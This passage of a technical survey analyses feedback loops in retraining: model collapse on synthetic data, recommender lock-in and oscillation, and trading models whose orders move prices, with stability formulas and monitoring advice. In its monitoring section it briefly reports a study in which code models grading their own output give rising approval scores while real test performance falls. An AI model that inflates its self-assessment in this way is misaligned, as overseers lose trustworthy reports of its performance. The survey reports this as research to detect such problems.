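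For example, suppose model A halves the errors it receives, model B multiplies them by 1.6, and each takes all its synthetic data from the other. An error that passes through both models is multiplied by 0.8, so the network is stable even though B amplifies errors. If B took 70% of its synthetic data from itself, its own errors would return multiplied by 1.12, and stability would no longer be guaranteed. As with the sensitivity ratio, failing the test does not prove instability. The analysis also assumes that a fixed point exists.

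The same team tested four image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. In every network, image quality fell as the share of synthetic training data rose. Shorter feedback routes reduced the damage here but sometimes increased it in a simpler test on artificial data, so route length is a poor guide to risk.

Stability also has a drawback, because connected models become more alike. If two models with different real data each take half of their training data from the other, the difference between their average outputs shrinks to a third of the difference between the averages of their real data. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, found that a text model and an image model that train each other lose variety faster than either would if the other stayed fixed. Adding outside text and images prevented the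 collapse.

### Whether such a loop can cycle

No published work appears to demonstrate a cycle or chaos in a self-consuming loop. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats successive model versions as a dynamical system, but the effects it lists are loss of the distribution's tails, dependence on the share of real data, and shrinking variety. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that two interacting models in a loop with human curation approach a single stable point if the share of real data is large enough.

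*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users choose the outputs that will train the next model, and their tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without real data, an item with a large enough early lead displaces all the others. Adding enough real data makes the loop settle on the same mixture wherever it starts.

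Simple calculations show that two models can produce a two-step cycle if each learns only from the other's output, with unlimited samples. At each retrain, each model becomes a copy of what the other was. Even a little real data makes the cycle fade. If 10% of the data are real, the difference between the models is multiplied by −0.9 at each retrain. Someone who saw only one of the models could easily conclude that it was overshooting.

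Users who tire of familiar content could cause a more lasting cycle. Suppose there are only two kinds of output, and the first has share p. In the curation model, when users choose from many candidates, each item's share is multiplied by exp(τ × reward) and then rescaled, where τ measures how sharply users choose. Let the reward be 0.4 − p for the first kind and −(1 − p) for the second, so that both become less attractive as they become more common. The log-odds of the first kind then change by

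−2τ(p − 0.7)

Piliouras and Yu's simulated market follows this rule, with u = 2τ. The loop settles if τ is below about 4.8, cycles just above that, and is chaotic at 7.5. These are strong reactions. At the stability limit, a rise in p from 0.7 to 0.8 would cut the odds of choosing the first kind by about 60%. The example uses no real data, and there is no evidence that users behave this way. But a team that removes overused phrases from each training set has reason to watch for alternation, because its filter also reduces whatever has become common.

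### What to monitor

Ordinary validation scores can miss the early stages of collapse. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), they stayed stable at first while the model's predictive entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions, fell. A model's ratings of its own output are even less reliable. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Song, Cai and Zhao repeatedly retrained code models on programs that the same models had written and approved. In the clearest case, the approval scores rose while performance on fixed programming tests fell.

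No single measure is enough, so a team should track at least these four after every retrain:

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tail coverage | Choose rare but real examples before the loop starts, and record the probability the model gives each one | Problems in common cases |
| Lexical diversity | Count distinct four-word sequences in a fixed number of outputs, with the same prompts and a separate seed for each text | Nonsense that never repeats itself |
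| Frozen real test set | Test on human data from before the loop started, and never train on them | Early loss of rare cases |
| Agreement between seeds | Repeat a few generations with different seeds and compare the results | Errors that all the runs share |

Diversity scores can miss degraded text, so they should be used alongside the frozen test. Even without shared seeds, the diversity score of Granite-3.3-2B, one of Liu and Han's models, stayed near 1 while its text broke down into brackets and punctuation.

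Comparing runs with different seeds can help find the cause. If the runs drift in different directions, the cause is probably sampling error, and a larger sample should help. If they all lose the same kinds of content, the cause is more likely to be biased sampling, a filter or the training method. Each text within a run also needs its own seed. Otherwise, each run may collapse onto a different phrase, which would look like ordinary drift.

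A team can also screen incoming data before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines vocabulary diversity, the loss of rare word sequences and disagreement between several language models into one score. The score needs careful calibration, because a simple threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended. It was tested on text from single models but not on text from repeated retraining, so it cannot yet show how far a self-consuming loop has progressed.

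## Signs of an unstable loop in a recommender system

A recommender system predicts how people will respond to items and ranks them, and ranking can turn a tiny difference between two predictions into a large difference in how many people see each item. The loop multiplier can therefore be well above 1, and it can fall below −1 if people tire of what they see. In most published simulations, though, recommenders narrow towards a few items rather than oscillate.

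### Where the gain enters

The loop has four links:

1. The model scores every item for each user, usually by the predicted chance of a click.
2. The platform shows high-scoring items more often, or higher on the page.
3. Users click on some of what they see.
4. A new model trains on the logged clicks.

Much of the gain enters at the second link. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small score differences can lead to large differences in visibility even if every score is accurate. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model an item's share of exposure as proportional to exp(k × score), where a single number, here called k, sets the steepness. An item that scores 0.1 more than another gets 1.1 times as much exposure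 at k = 1 and 7.4 times as much at k = 20.

The gain also depends on what the next model learns from the clicks. Suppose two videos compete for the same slot, and each video's new score is the logarithm of its clicks in the last period. Clicks are exposure times appeal, so the difference d between the two scores follows

d(t+1) = a + k·d(t)

where a is the logarithm of the ratio of their appeal. The loop multiplier is simply k. If the first video is 10% more appealing and k is 0.8, the loop settles with the first video getting 61% more clicks. If k is 1.2, one video ends up with nearly all the exposure, and it need not be the better one. The weaker video wins if it starts with more than 1.61 times as many clicks as the other.

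Training on clicks per impression removes this effect, because extra exposure adds both clicks and impressions. Feedback then remains only if exposure changes the click rate itself, which can rise with a higher position or fall with repetition. Suppose doubling a video's exposure cuts its click rate by 13%, so that the rate varies as exposure to the power −0.2. The multiplier is then −0.2k. With a steep ranking, such as k = 6, the multiplier is −1.2, and even this mild drop in click rate makes the two videos take turns at the top in growing swings.

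Exposure also determines which items the next model can learn about. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) describes how an advertising system mainly displays the ads that its model predicts will earn the most revenue, so its predictions for rarely displayed ads are likely to be inaccurate. If the model overestimates an ad, the platform shows it and the next model learns from the poor results, but an underestimated ad is rarely shown, so its low estimate persists.

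### Burghardt and Lerman's simulation

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated how such errors affect the popularity of items. Each of 4,000 users had a fixed probability of choosing each of 200 items, which combined the user's tastes with a bias, a chance of choosing the item whatever its features. The recommender used matrix factorisation. It described each user and each item by a list of five numbers and predicted choices from how well the two lists matched. It started with data on a random 800 of the 800,000 user-item pairs. At each step it recommended one new item to every user, recorded the choices and retrained on all the data so far. After 200 steps it had offered every item to every user.

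Burghardt and Lerman tested a greedy recommender, which always picked the item with the highest predicted chance, and a version that sometimes picked an unseen item at random. They ran each setting ten times, with a new random starting sample each time, and compared the items' popularity after 100 steps. They also did five runs of a variant in which the bias differed between user-item pairs.

Under greedy recommendation, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. The stronger the users' bias, the less items' popularity correlated between runs, and the less it correlated with what users would have chosen if they had seen everything. With some random recommendations, both correlations were much higher. Prediction errors also fell much faster, and users chose more items in total, because the better training data more than made up for the random picks. In the variant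 with varying bias, the increase in items chosen was very small.

The users also had newly drawn tastes in each run, which alone should make popularity differ between runs. But Burghardt and Lerman report that keeping the tastes fixed did not significantly affect the results.

They call the sensitivity to initial conditions "reminiscent of chaotic systems" and leave testing that connection to future work. Their experiment cannot settle the question, because two random samples of 800 pairs differ too much to count as nearly identical starts, and the users' choices were random too. Lock-in could also explain the result. In the two-video loop with k = 1.2, different starts lead to opposite winners, but each outcome is steady, so the loop isn't chaotic. A proper test would compare pairs of runs that share all their random numbers and differ in a single starting record. It would also need a longer-lasting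 loop. In this one, every user sees every item exactly once, so runs with the same tastes must end with almost the same popularity at step 200, however much they differ at step 100.

### Loops that narrow without oscillating

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests change in response to recommendations. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changes that interest by the same amount in the other direction. The recommender shows five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms that deliberately try uncertain items soon narrowed their recommendations to the five items for which clicks increased interest most.

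Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in any item the system keeps showing will degenerate, so the recommender can only affect how fast this happens. In their simulations, interests degenerated fastest under a recommender that knew them exactly, more slowly under the learning algorithms, and slowest under random recommendation. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a loop is stable. An appendix also covers the linear loop, including the case where interest alternates between two levels, but the simulations show only drift.

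Kalimeris and colleagues study a recommender that takes a gradient step after each round of recommendations instead of refitting completely. In their setup, users like high-scoring items slightly more than the model predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The loop's only fixed point, a user with no preferences, is unstable because each update multiplies the preferences by a matrix whose eigenvalues are all above 1. The overall strength of the preferences therefore grows at every step. In one simulated setting, with item features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the multiplier at this fixed point is about 1.19, so a weak preference doubles in about four updates. The preferences don't overshoot and alternate, because no eigenvalue is negative.

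The scores in this loop diverge while exposure settles on a small group of items, so the system would look stable to a team that charted only exposure. Steeper rankings concentrated exposure faster, with both synthetic items and real film and song ratings.

Simulations that start from real purchases and retrain periodically also show concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few get nearly all the purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories, with a new model every month. As the adoption rate, the share of purchases that customers took from the recommendations, went from zero to 100%, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread on average. The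 average Gini coefficient for individual customers fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. Total demand, however, usually became more concentrated. One algorithm, LightGCN, recommended only the 20 most popular categories. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, which left total demand about as concentrated at full adoption as at zero.

The individual Gini coefficient covers only the products a customer has bought, so someone who buys two products equally often counts as perfectly diverse. This weakens the individual result. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, examines change over time using Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. At any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell month after month. It started higher when adoption was higher, but still declined. It also declined at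 an adoption rate of zero, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. When simulated customers choose for themselves, they pick partly from their past purchases, which probably narrows their choices even without recommendations.

Total demand in the 2026 simulations became more concentrated, but at a slowing pace, as if approaching a limit. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient for Amazon after two years was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. These simulations would probably have missed an oscillation, because they measure accumulated purchases and average over several runs. An item that was popular every other month would look moderately popular throughout. Both studies retrain monthly, and the earlier one leaves the effect of retraining frequency to future work.

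A loop can also settle on an outcome worse than its starting point. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (2026), Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study users who adapt to an AI system that retrains greedily, without exploring. Even when the system and its users have the same goal, every version of the problem has some chance of stabilising at a suboptimal outcome. In some versions, the loop converges to an outcome strictly worse than the initial one. The model describes AI systems that people prompt, not ranked feeds, though the suboptimal outcomes come from limited exploration, as in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation. A team can check whether its system has become worse than it was at launch by keeping the launch model and occasionally running it on a small share of traffic.

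### Comparing rankings across retrains

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two models order the same n items. If D is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four successive models rank six videos as follows:

| Video | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
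|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The platform is switching between two rankings. Models 1 and 3 have a rank correlation of 0.89, and models 2 and 4 have one of 0.94. The ranking looks random if only consecutive models are compared. Between models 1 and 2, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 0. The squares add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/210 = 0.09. The next two consecutive pairs give −0.09 and −0.14.

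A team should calculate the correlation between models' item rankings at gaps of one, two, three and more retrains. Noise in training lowers the correlation about equally at every gap. Gradual change in tastes or in the catalogue lowers it further as the gap widens. If the model alternates between two rankings, the correlation is low at odd gaps and high at even ones. Six videos are far too few for this test, but using a whole catalogue can also mislead, because thousands of rarely shown items may have almost identical scores and change order at every retrain without any user noticing. It is better to compare only items that rank near the top in at least one of the models.

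Low correlation can have causes other than feedback. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh et al., 2022) found, in experiments on four data sets, that changing one random interaction of one user drastically changed the recommendations for all users. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) reports that two copies of a model with the same settings and training data can differ by 20% or more in the engagement rates they predict for individual items, even when their average accuracy is identical. More training data doesn't reduce these differences.

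The team therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by training two copies of the model on the same log and correlating their rankings. If the copies correlate at 0.9, then a correlation of 0.89 between models two retrains apart is about as high as training noise allows, and 0.09 between consecutive models is far too low for training noise to explain. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose an offline protocol that measures how well an algorithm retains old patterns when retrained and how quickly it adapts to new ones. The protocol uses fixed historical data, which the model's recommendations cannot affect, so its results show how much a ranking changes without feedback.

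Twin runs test whether the effect of the loop's starting point fades over time. On a live platform, a team can split its users at random into two groups and give each group its own model, trained only on that group's clicks. If successive models agree within each group but the groups drift apart, each loop has probably settled into one of several possible outcomes. If rankings keep changing within both groups and the groups also disagree, the cause may be chaos or unreliable training. The baseline for comparison is the agreement between two models trained on random halves of one shared log, because smaller samples alone reduce agreement.

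### Exposure, accuracy and calibration

A two-step cycle should also show up in single items, whose exposure rises after one retrain and falls after the next. The team can calculate each item's share of impressions between retrains and look for items that keep alternating. Some items will alternate by chance. If exposure varied purely at random, each item would have a 2.8% chance of alternating perfectly through ten periods, so about 2,800 items in a catalogue of 100,000 would do so. The team can guard against this by selecting the alternating items from one stretch of the record and checking whether they still alternate in the next. Weekly habits can produce the same pattern if the platform retrains twice a week. Moving the retraining days would separate the two causes, because a pattern caused by retraining should move with them.

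The popularity Gini coefficient can detect narrowing, but it is nearly useless for detecting cycles because it does not depend on which items are popular. If two videos swap between 90% and 10% of the exposure at every retrain, the coefficient is 0.4 each time. Measured over two periods together, it is 0, which looks like perfect equality. The coefficient can also rise for harmless reasons. If a platform doubles its catalogue by adding unseen items, a coefficient of 0.6 becomes 0.8. The team should therefore keep the item set and period length fixed. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, even a recommender that knew every user's true preferences started with a high coefficient, because it offered the best items first.

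A widening gap between offline and live results can mean that the logs increasingly reflect the model's own choices. The team measures this gap by comparing each new model's improvement on logged data with its improvement in a live test. According to *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), advertising companies typically cannot evaluate a trained model reliably without deploying it. A common partial remedy is progressive validation, in which the model predicts each new example before training on it. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes its use for Google's search ads. Progressive validation keeps the evaluation current, but the examples still come from ads that the system chose to show.

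Some gap between offline and live results is normal. When a team picks the best of twenty candidates on logged data, the winner will usually do worse live, because part of its lead was luck. Shamir and Lin add that a model can perform well in an experiment and badly after the company retrains it for production. Neither problem should make the gap grow steadily from one launch to the next.

Randomly exposed traffic gives the most direct evidence. The platform fills a small share of impressions, perhaps 1%, with items drawn at random from everything it could have shown. It then groups these impressions by predicted click rate and compares the predicted and actual rates in each group. The comparison has to be within groups because, as Anil and colleagues note, training usually makes predictions correct on average across a data set while individual predictions remain biased.

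Suppose the model predicts a 2% click rate for a group of videos, but 5% of people click when the videos are shown at random. With 10,000 random impressions, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The platform has been hiding videos that people like, and ordinary logs would hardly reveal it because they contain few impressions of those videos. However, a noisy model always underrates some of its lowest-scoring items, because random error is part of the reason they scored so low. A gap that grows with each retrain therefore suggests an unstable loop much more strongly than one that was there at launch.

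The random items must appear in the same slots as ordinary recommendations, or differences in position will distort the result. The team should also keep this traffic out of training, so that it remains an independent test. The test still covers only people who continue to use the platform. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows that when users choose between platforms, a model that learns only from the users it attracts can become arbitrarily bad for the whole population.

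| Sign | How to compute it | Innocent explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank correlation between successive models | Correlate rankings of the same leading items at gaps of one, two and three retrains | Unreliable training, changing tastes, new items | Compare with two copies trained on the same log |
| Low rank correlation between twin runs | Give two random groups of users separate models and logs, then correlate item popularity | Smaller samples, chance differences between groups | Compare with models trained on random halves of a shared log |
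| Items alternating between high and low exposure | Track each item's share of impressions between retrains | Chance, weekly habits, scheduled promotions | Follow the same items through later retrains, and move the retraining day |
| Rising popularity Gini coefficient | Compare exposure across a fixed set of items over equal periods | A few items really are better, or the catalogue has grown | See whether the most exposed items also get the most clicks on random traffic |
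| Widening gap between offline and live results | Subtract live improvement from offline improvement at each launch | Lucky winners among many candidates, delayed clicks, outside drift | Repeat the offline evaluation on random traffic |
| Worsening calibration on random traffic | Compare predicted and actual click rates within groups of similar predictions | Noisy scores, different positions on the page | Use identical slots and see whether the gap grows with each retrain |

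Several of these signs can appear in a loop that is merely narrowing. Only the first three are much help in detecting oscillation, and a stable loop with a multiplier near −1 can also produce the alternating pattern when noise disturbs it. If the signs agree, randomly perturbing live predictions, as Wager and colleagues did, measures the feedback more directly.

### How little is known from real platforms

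The research literature appears to contain no documented case of a named recommender platform oscillating or becoming chaotic because of retraining. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Barlacchi and colleagues list limited access to company data, short observation periods and results that are hard to reproduce among the obstacles to studying feedback on real platforms. Companies also have little reason to publish such failures.

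The closest account comes from Shamir and Lin at Google, who write that differences between supposedly identical models grow when each model's recommendations become its own training data, because their data sets gradually diverge. This resembles a twin run whose copies move apart, although the cause could be chaos, lock-in or accumulated noise. Many of the systems they describe learn continuously from new examples, so there may be no retraining period to look for, and a team would have to compare snapshots taken at regular intervals.

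In a live experiment on Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues identified users for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week contained borderline nudity. The platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that reducing exposure to this content can benefit users. It doesn't show that feedback had caused the high exposure, since some of these users may have liked such videos from the start.

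Other field studies measure variety, and their results conflict. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, a controlled experiment on a retail site found that recommendations made individual purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse, while studies of Spotify found that recommendations made listening less diverse. Earlier research on the film site MovieLens reported that recommendations narrowed over time. When Jiang and colleagues applied their theory to MovieLens data, whether they found this narrowing depended on how they estimated users' interests.

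## Signs of an unstable loop in a trading system

A trading model's orders move the prices on which the next model trains. If a model predicts that a bond will rise and enough money follows the prediction, the buying uses up the expected gain, and the next model learns a weaker or even opposite signal. The loop multiplier b can therefore easily be negative in trading, whereas most simulated recommenders drift in one direction. Markets also contain a much faster loop, in which trades set off other trades, and evidence about that loop is easy to mistake for evidence about retraining.

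### Two loops at different speeds

In the fast loop, a trade moves the price, programs react to the new price, and their trades move it again. Each cycle can take less than a second, and the trading rules stay the same throughout. In the slow loop, a desk refits its models every few days or weeks to prices that its earlier models helped set.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened in the fast loop. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) reports a peak of 194 price changes in one second in a widely traded stock-index future, compared with an average of about 1.5 per second in 2008. The crash lasted less than an hour, so a model refitted daily or weekly would have kept the same parameters throughout, and no deviation could have passed from one model to its successor. The crash shows that fixed trading rules can amplify a fall in prices, but not whether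 those rules would settle if their owners kept refitting them. A slow loop could also alternate from month to month without causing any disorderly trading.

Slower episodes are also weak evidence. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) cites the August 2007 crisis among quantitative funds as the standard example of similar strategies failing together. The crisis is evidence that funds held similar positions, which matters for the slow loop too, but it doesn't show that refitting caused the losses.

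New prices can also change a model's forecasts and orders between refits, because they enter its inputs even when its parameters are frozen (Shimao, 2026, *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*). A desk can separate this effect from the effect of a refit by running the previous model on current inputs. Any difference between its orders and the new model's orders comes from the refit.

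### Bond dealers who retrain on their own trades

*REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) studies dealers in corporate bonds, which mostly trade through individual quotes instead of on an exchange. A dealer quotes a half-spread, the distance between the middle price and the price at which it will buy or sell. A narrow spread wins more business, but it also attracts informed traders, who trade just before prices move and leave the dealer with the loss. After each period, the dealer refits its model to the trades its own quotes attracted.

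Let U(h) be the volume from ordinary clients, which falls exponentially at rate k as the spread widens, and let T be the volume from informed traders. The refitted model treats T as fixed at its latest level, and picks the spread that maximises

h·U(h) + h·T − ψT − w(h − h₀)² − R(h)

Here ψ is the loss on each unit of informed trading, w penalises quotes far from a reference spread h₀, and R is the cost of holding inventory. At the best spread the slope of this profit is zero:

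U(h)(1 − kh) + T − 2w(h − h₀) − R′(h) = 0

If T rises by one unit, the best spread widens by 1/C, where C is the curvature of the profit:

C = k·U(h)·(2 − kh) + 2w + R″

A wider spread then drives informed traders away. If S is the rate at which their volume falls as the spread widens, each refit multiplies a small deviation in the spread by

b = −S/C

Nagarajan and Ashok call the size of this number, S/C, the retraining modulus. It has the form of the general sensitivity ratio but uses local values, which a desk can estimate from its own quotes and trades. The desk needs three quantities: how strongly ordinary volume responds to the spread (k), how sharply profit curves around its maximum (C), and how quickly informed volume grows as the spread narrows (S).

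The minus sign means that the spread alternates between wide and narrow. Informed volume is high after a period of narrow quotes. The refitted model treats that volume as guaranteed, so it widens the spread, which raises its predicted profit. The informed traders then leave, and the next model, with less volume to treat as guaranteed, narrows the spread again. The loss ψ affects the dealer's profit but not b, because the model treats the total loss to informed traders as fixed.

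Suppose ordinary clients trade 10 million dollars a day at a half-spread of 1 unit, and k is 0.5. Their response contributes 0.5 × 10 × 1.5 = 7.5 to the curvature. If the other two terms add 1.5, C is 9. If S is 4.5, b is −0.5 and the loop settles quickly. If S is 10.8, b is −1.2 and each refit overshoots by more than the last.

Nagarajan and Ashok tested the formula in a simulated market with several bonds, both kinds of client and dealer inventories. The simulator also capped informed volume and let trading raise the market's liquidity, two effects the formula leaves out. They tried seven values of a feedback gain, which scales how strongly informed volume responds to the spread, with eight random seeds for each value. To measure the modulus, they ran pairs of deployments with the same random numbers, one at a slightly wider spread and one at a slightly narrower spread, and compared the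 spreads that refitting produced next. They used a similar method for competing dealers.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus at a gain of 2 | 0.426 | 0.390 |
| Gain at which the modulus reaches 1 | 4.70 | 3.17 |
| Modulus with two competing dealers | 1.571 | 1.369 |
| Modulus with three competing dealers | 2.357 | 2.480 |

The first row shows the agreement within 8% that Nagarajan and Ashok report for a loop that settles. The second row is more worrying, because a desk operating at a gain of 4 would have passed the test even though its loop measured as unstable. The error arose mainly because the dealer's own trading had raised liquidity to about 2.3 times the assumed level. With the actual liquidity, the formula gives a threshold between 2.8 and 3.0, which is slightly cautious. But a desk learns the actual liquidity only by trading, so it should repeat the calculation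 after launch.

Above the threshold, the measurements become unreliable. At a gain of 8, the eight seeds gave moduli from 0.03 to 2.05. The test also used the dealer's operating spread, which was not the loop's stable point. As the gain rises, the stable spread widens, and informed volume responds less to further changes. With the default settings, the predicted modulus at the stable point never exceeds 0.61. The measured threshold therefore describes how strongly refitting reacts at the dealer's operating spread, and a strong reaction there does not prove that the loop would never settle.

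Competition adds to the instability because the dealers share one pool of informed traders. If every informed trader whom one dealer turns away goes to another, the formula multiplies the modulus by the number of dealers. A single dealer in this test had a modulus of 0.786 and would settle alone, but two dealers together were unstable, so a desk that tested only its own model would miss the instability. The measured modulus rose 1.74-fold with two dealers and 3.16-fold with three. These figures come from a single random seed. Differences between the dealers' spreads almost vanished after one refit, so the dealers widened and narrowed their spreads together.

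Smaller updates helped, as they did in Piliouras and Yu's simulated market. In a setting where a full refit had a multiplier of about 1.2 in absolute value, a dealer that took only five gradient steps from its deployed spread had a measured value of 0.70, but one that took eight had 1.54. In another unstable setting, ordinary retraining collapsed to a half-spread of 0.16. A version that used a fixed exponential formula to estimate how informed volume responds to the spread settled at 3.19. A neural network that had to learn this response without the formula failed to settle because the deployed spreads varied too little to reveal it.

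Nagarajan and Ashok also applied the formula to market data from 1990 to 2026. From calm to crisis periods, the value of S that would destabilise retraining fell by a factor of about 4.4 for safer bonds and 4.3 for riskier ones. But dealers widened their spreads in crises, so the estimated modulus at the quoted spreads also fell, from 0.85 to 0.14 for the safer bonds. By this estimate, retraining is closest to instability when markets are calm. The data are public proxies rather than individual dealers' trades, so the ordering of calm and crisis periods is more reliable than the exact values.

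### When many funds follow the same signal

Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, derive a threshold for funds whose models lead them to the same trade. Two of their symbols already have other meanings here, so κ replaces their ρ and d replaces their b:

- N is the number of funds.
- λ is the amount by which each unit of their combined position lowers the return they earn.
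- a is the position a fund takes for each unit of signal.
- κ is the share of the last return that enters the next signal.
- d is the position a fund takes directly for each unit of the last return.
- c is the strength of a penalty on the combined position.

The multiplier follows in three steps.

1. Each fund wants a position of a(s + κr) + dr, where s is the outside signal and r is the last return. If that return is higher by 1, the desired position rises by aκ + d.
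2. The penalty reduces each fund's position by c times the combined position Q. Adding up all N funds gives Q = N × (desired position) − cNQ, so Q is N/(1 + cN) times the desired position.
3. The combined position lowers the next return by λQ.

Each round therefore multiplies a deviation in the return by

b = −λN(aκ + d)/(1 + cN)

With λ = 0.02, N = 40 and aκ + d = 1.5, the numerator is 1.2. The table shows the path of a return that starts one percentage point above its stable value.

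| c | b | Deviation over the next four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.20, 1.44, −1.73, 2.07 |
| 0.01 | −0.86 | −0.86, 0.73, −0.63, 0.54 |

Any penalty above 0.005 makes this loop settle. Without a penalty, the market stays stable with up to 33 such funds, and with a penalty of c = 0.01 it stays stable with up to 49. A penalty of 0.03 or more keeps it stable however many funds join, because the penalty then grows with the number of funds at least as fast as the price impact does.

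Benhamou and colleagues call the alternation "oscillatory deleveraging". A good return attracts money, the larger positions lower the next return, and the funds then cut back. Whether larger positions lower or raise the return depends on how it is measured. If the return included the price rise caused by the purchases, buying could raise it, and the same threshold would mark runaway growth instead of alternation. The update rule is linear, so it cannot produce chaos. In Piliouras and Yu's theorem for competing predictors, chaos comes from a nonlinear update rule.

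This model fixes the response aκ + d and includes no retraining. The result applies to retraining only if each refit responds to the latest returns in roughly this way, for example because the trading model trains on a short recent window. A desk with a longer window would respond less to any single return, but its successive models would share training data, which complicates the simple multiplier.

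A fund has little reason to adopt the penalty if other funds don't. In a related example by Benhamou and colleagues, ten funds each choose a position of 0.476 because each bears only part of the cost of its trades, although all would do better at 0.333. Benhamou and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty on ten exchange-traded funds over 760 weeks. With the penalty, the largest loss from a previous peak was 14.1% instead of 23.6%, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points. The test used only public prices, and it would have needed data on holdings and order flow to show whether AI systems had crowded into the same trades.

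### Why a backtest can miss the feedback

A backtest measures how a model would have performed on past prices, which do not include the effect of its own future trades. Schmitt proves that this gap can reverse the ranking of two models. Let H be a signal with a variance of 1, and suppose the next return is H plus noise when nobody trades on it. A model predicts cH, where c is now the weight it puts on the signal. When funds trade on the prediction, the return becomes

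H − G·cH + noise

where G combines price impact with the amount of capital that follows the model. The average squared error, leaving out the noise, is (1 − c)² in the backtest and (1 − (1 + G)c)² in live trading.

| G | Error with c = 1 | Error with c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (backtest) | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The model that is perfect in the backtest becomes the worse one once G passes 0.6. Schmitt doesn't study repeated refitting, but the result can be extended to it. Refitting a model with weight c to the live returns gives a new weight of 1 − Gc, so this is the straight-line loop with s = 1 and b = −G. If G is 0.6, refitting settles on a weight of 0.625, which removes the extra error. If G is 1.2, the weights swing back and forth by more each time, and each refit makes the next error larger.

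Schmitt also proves that G cannot be estimated from history that excludes the model's trades, however long, because every value of G is consistent with the same past prices. Randomly varying the orders makes it possible to estimate G, as in Wager and colleagues' perturbation test. Schmitt's proof assumes that impact is proportional to order size. Real impact grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of order size, so a straight line fitted to small orders would overstate the effect of large ones.

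Feedback can also make forecasts look better than they are. In Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, the price moves steadily towards the valuation that the dominant trading models imply:

change in price = p × (models' valuation − price) + random movement

If the price closes 10% of its gap from the valuation each day, the gap halves in about seven days, whether or not the valuation was right. Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that a stable state exists, in which the dominant strategy is the best response to the prices it produces, but this doesn't guarantee that refitting will reach it. A trading desk in such a market might see small forecast errors while prices drift away from what the asset is worth, so it also needs a measure of value that does not come from recent prices.

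### Simulated markets that keep retraining

Shimao simulated markets in which investors with neural networks trade, produce a new price history and then retrain on it. Some investors use a small network, others use a large one, and a third group retrains its own model but never upgrades it. In a separate calculation without sampling error, the precision with which prices revealed investors' private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 because of better AI, then to 2.07 because of retraining. In one example, much of the loss from retraining came from investors who had not upgraded but had learned from prices that others had changed.

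In the neural markets, Shimao continued retraining for twelve rounds. A run counted as settled if the precision of prices and the investors' responses to private information each changed by less than 0.5% in each of the last three rounds. None of the nine runs with fresh random data settled, but all three runs that reused the same random shocks did. None of the twelve runs showed a two-step cycle. This suggests that sampling noise, not overshooting, kept the models changing, although twelve rounds are too few to rule out a longer or later cycle.

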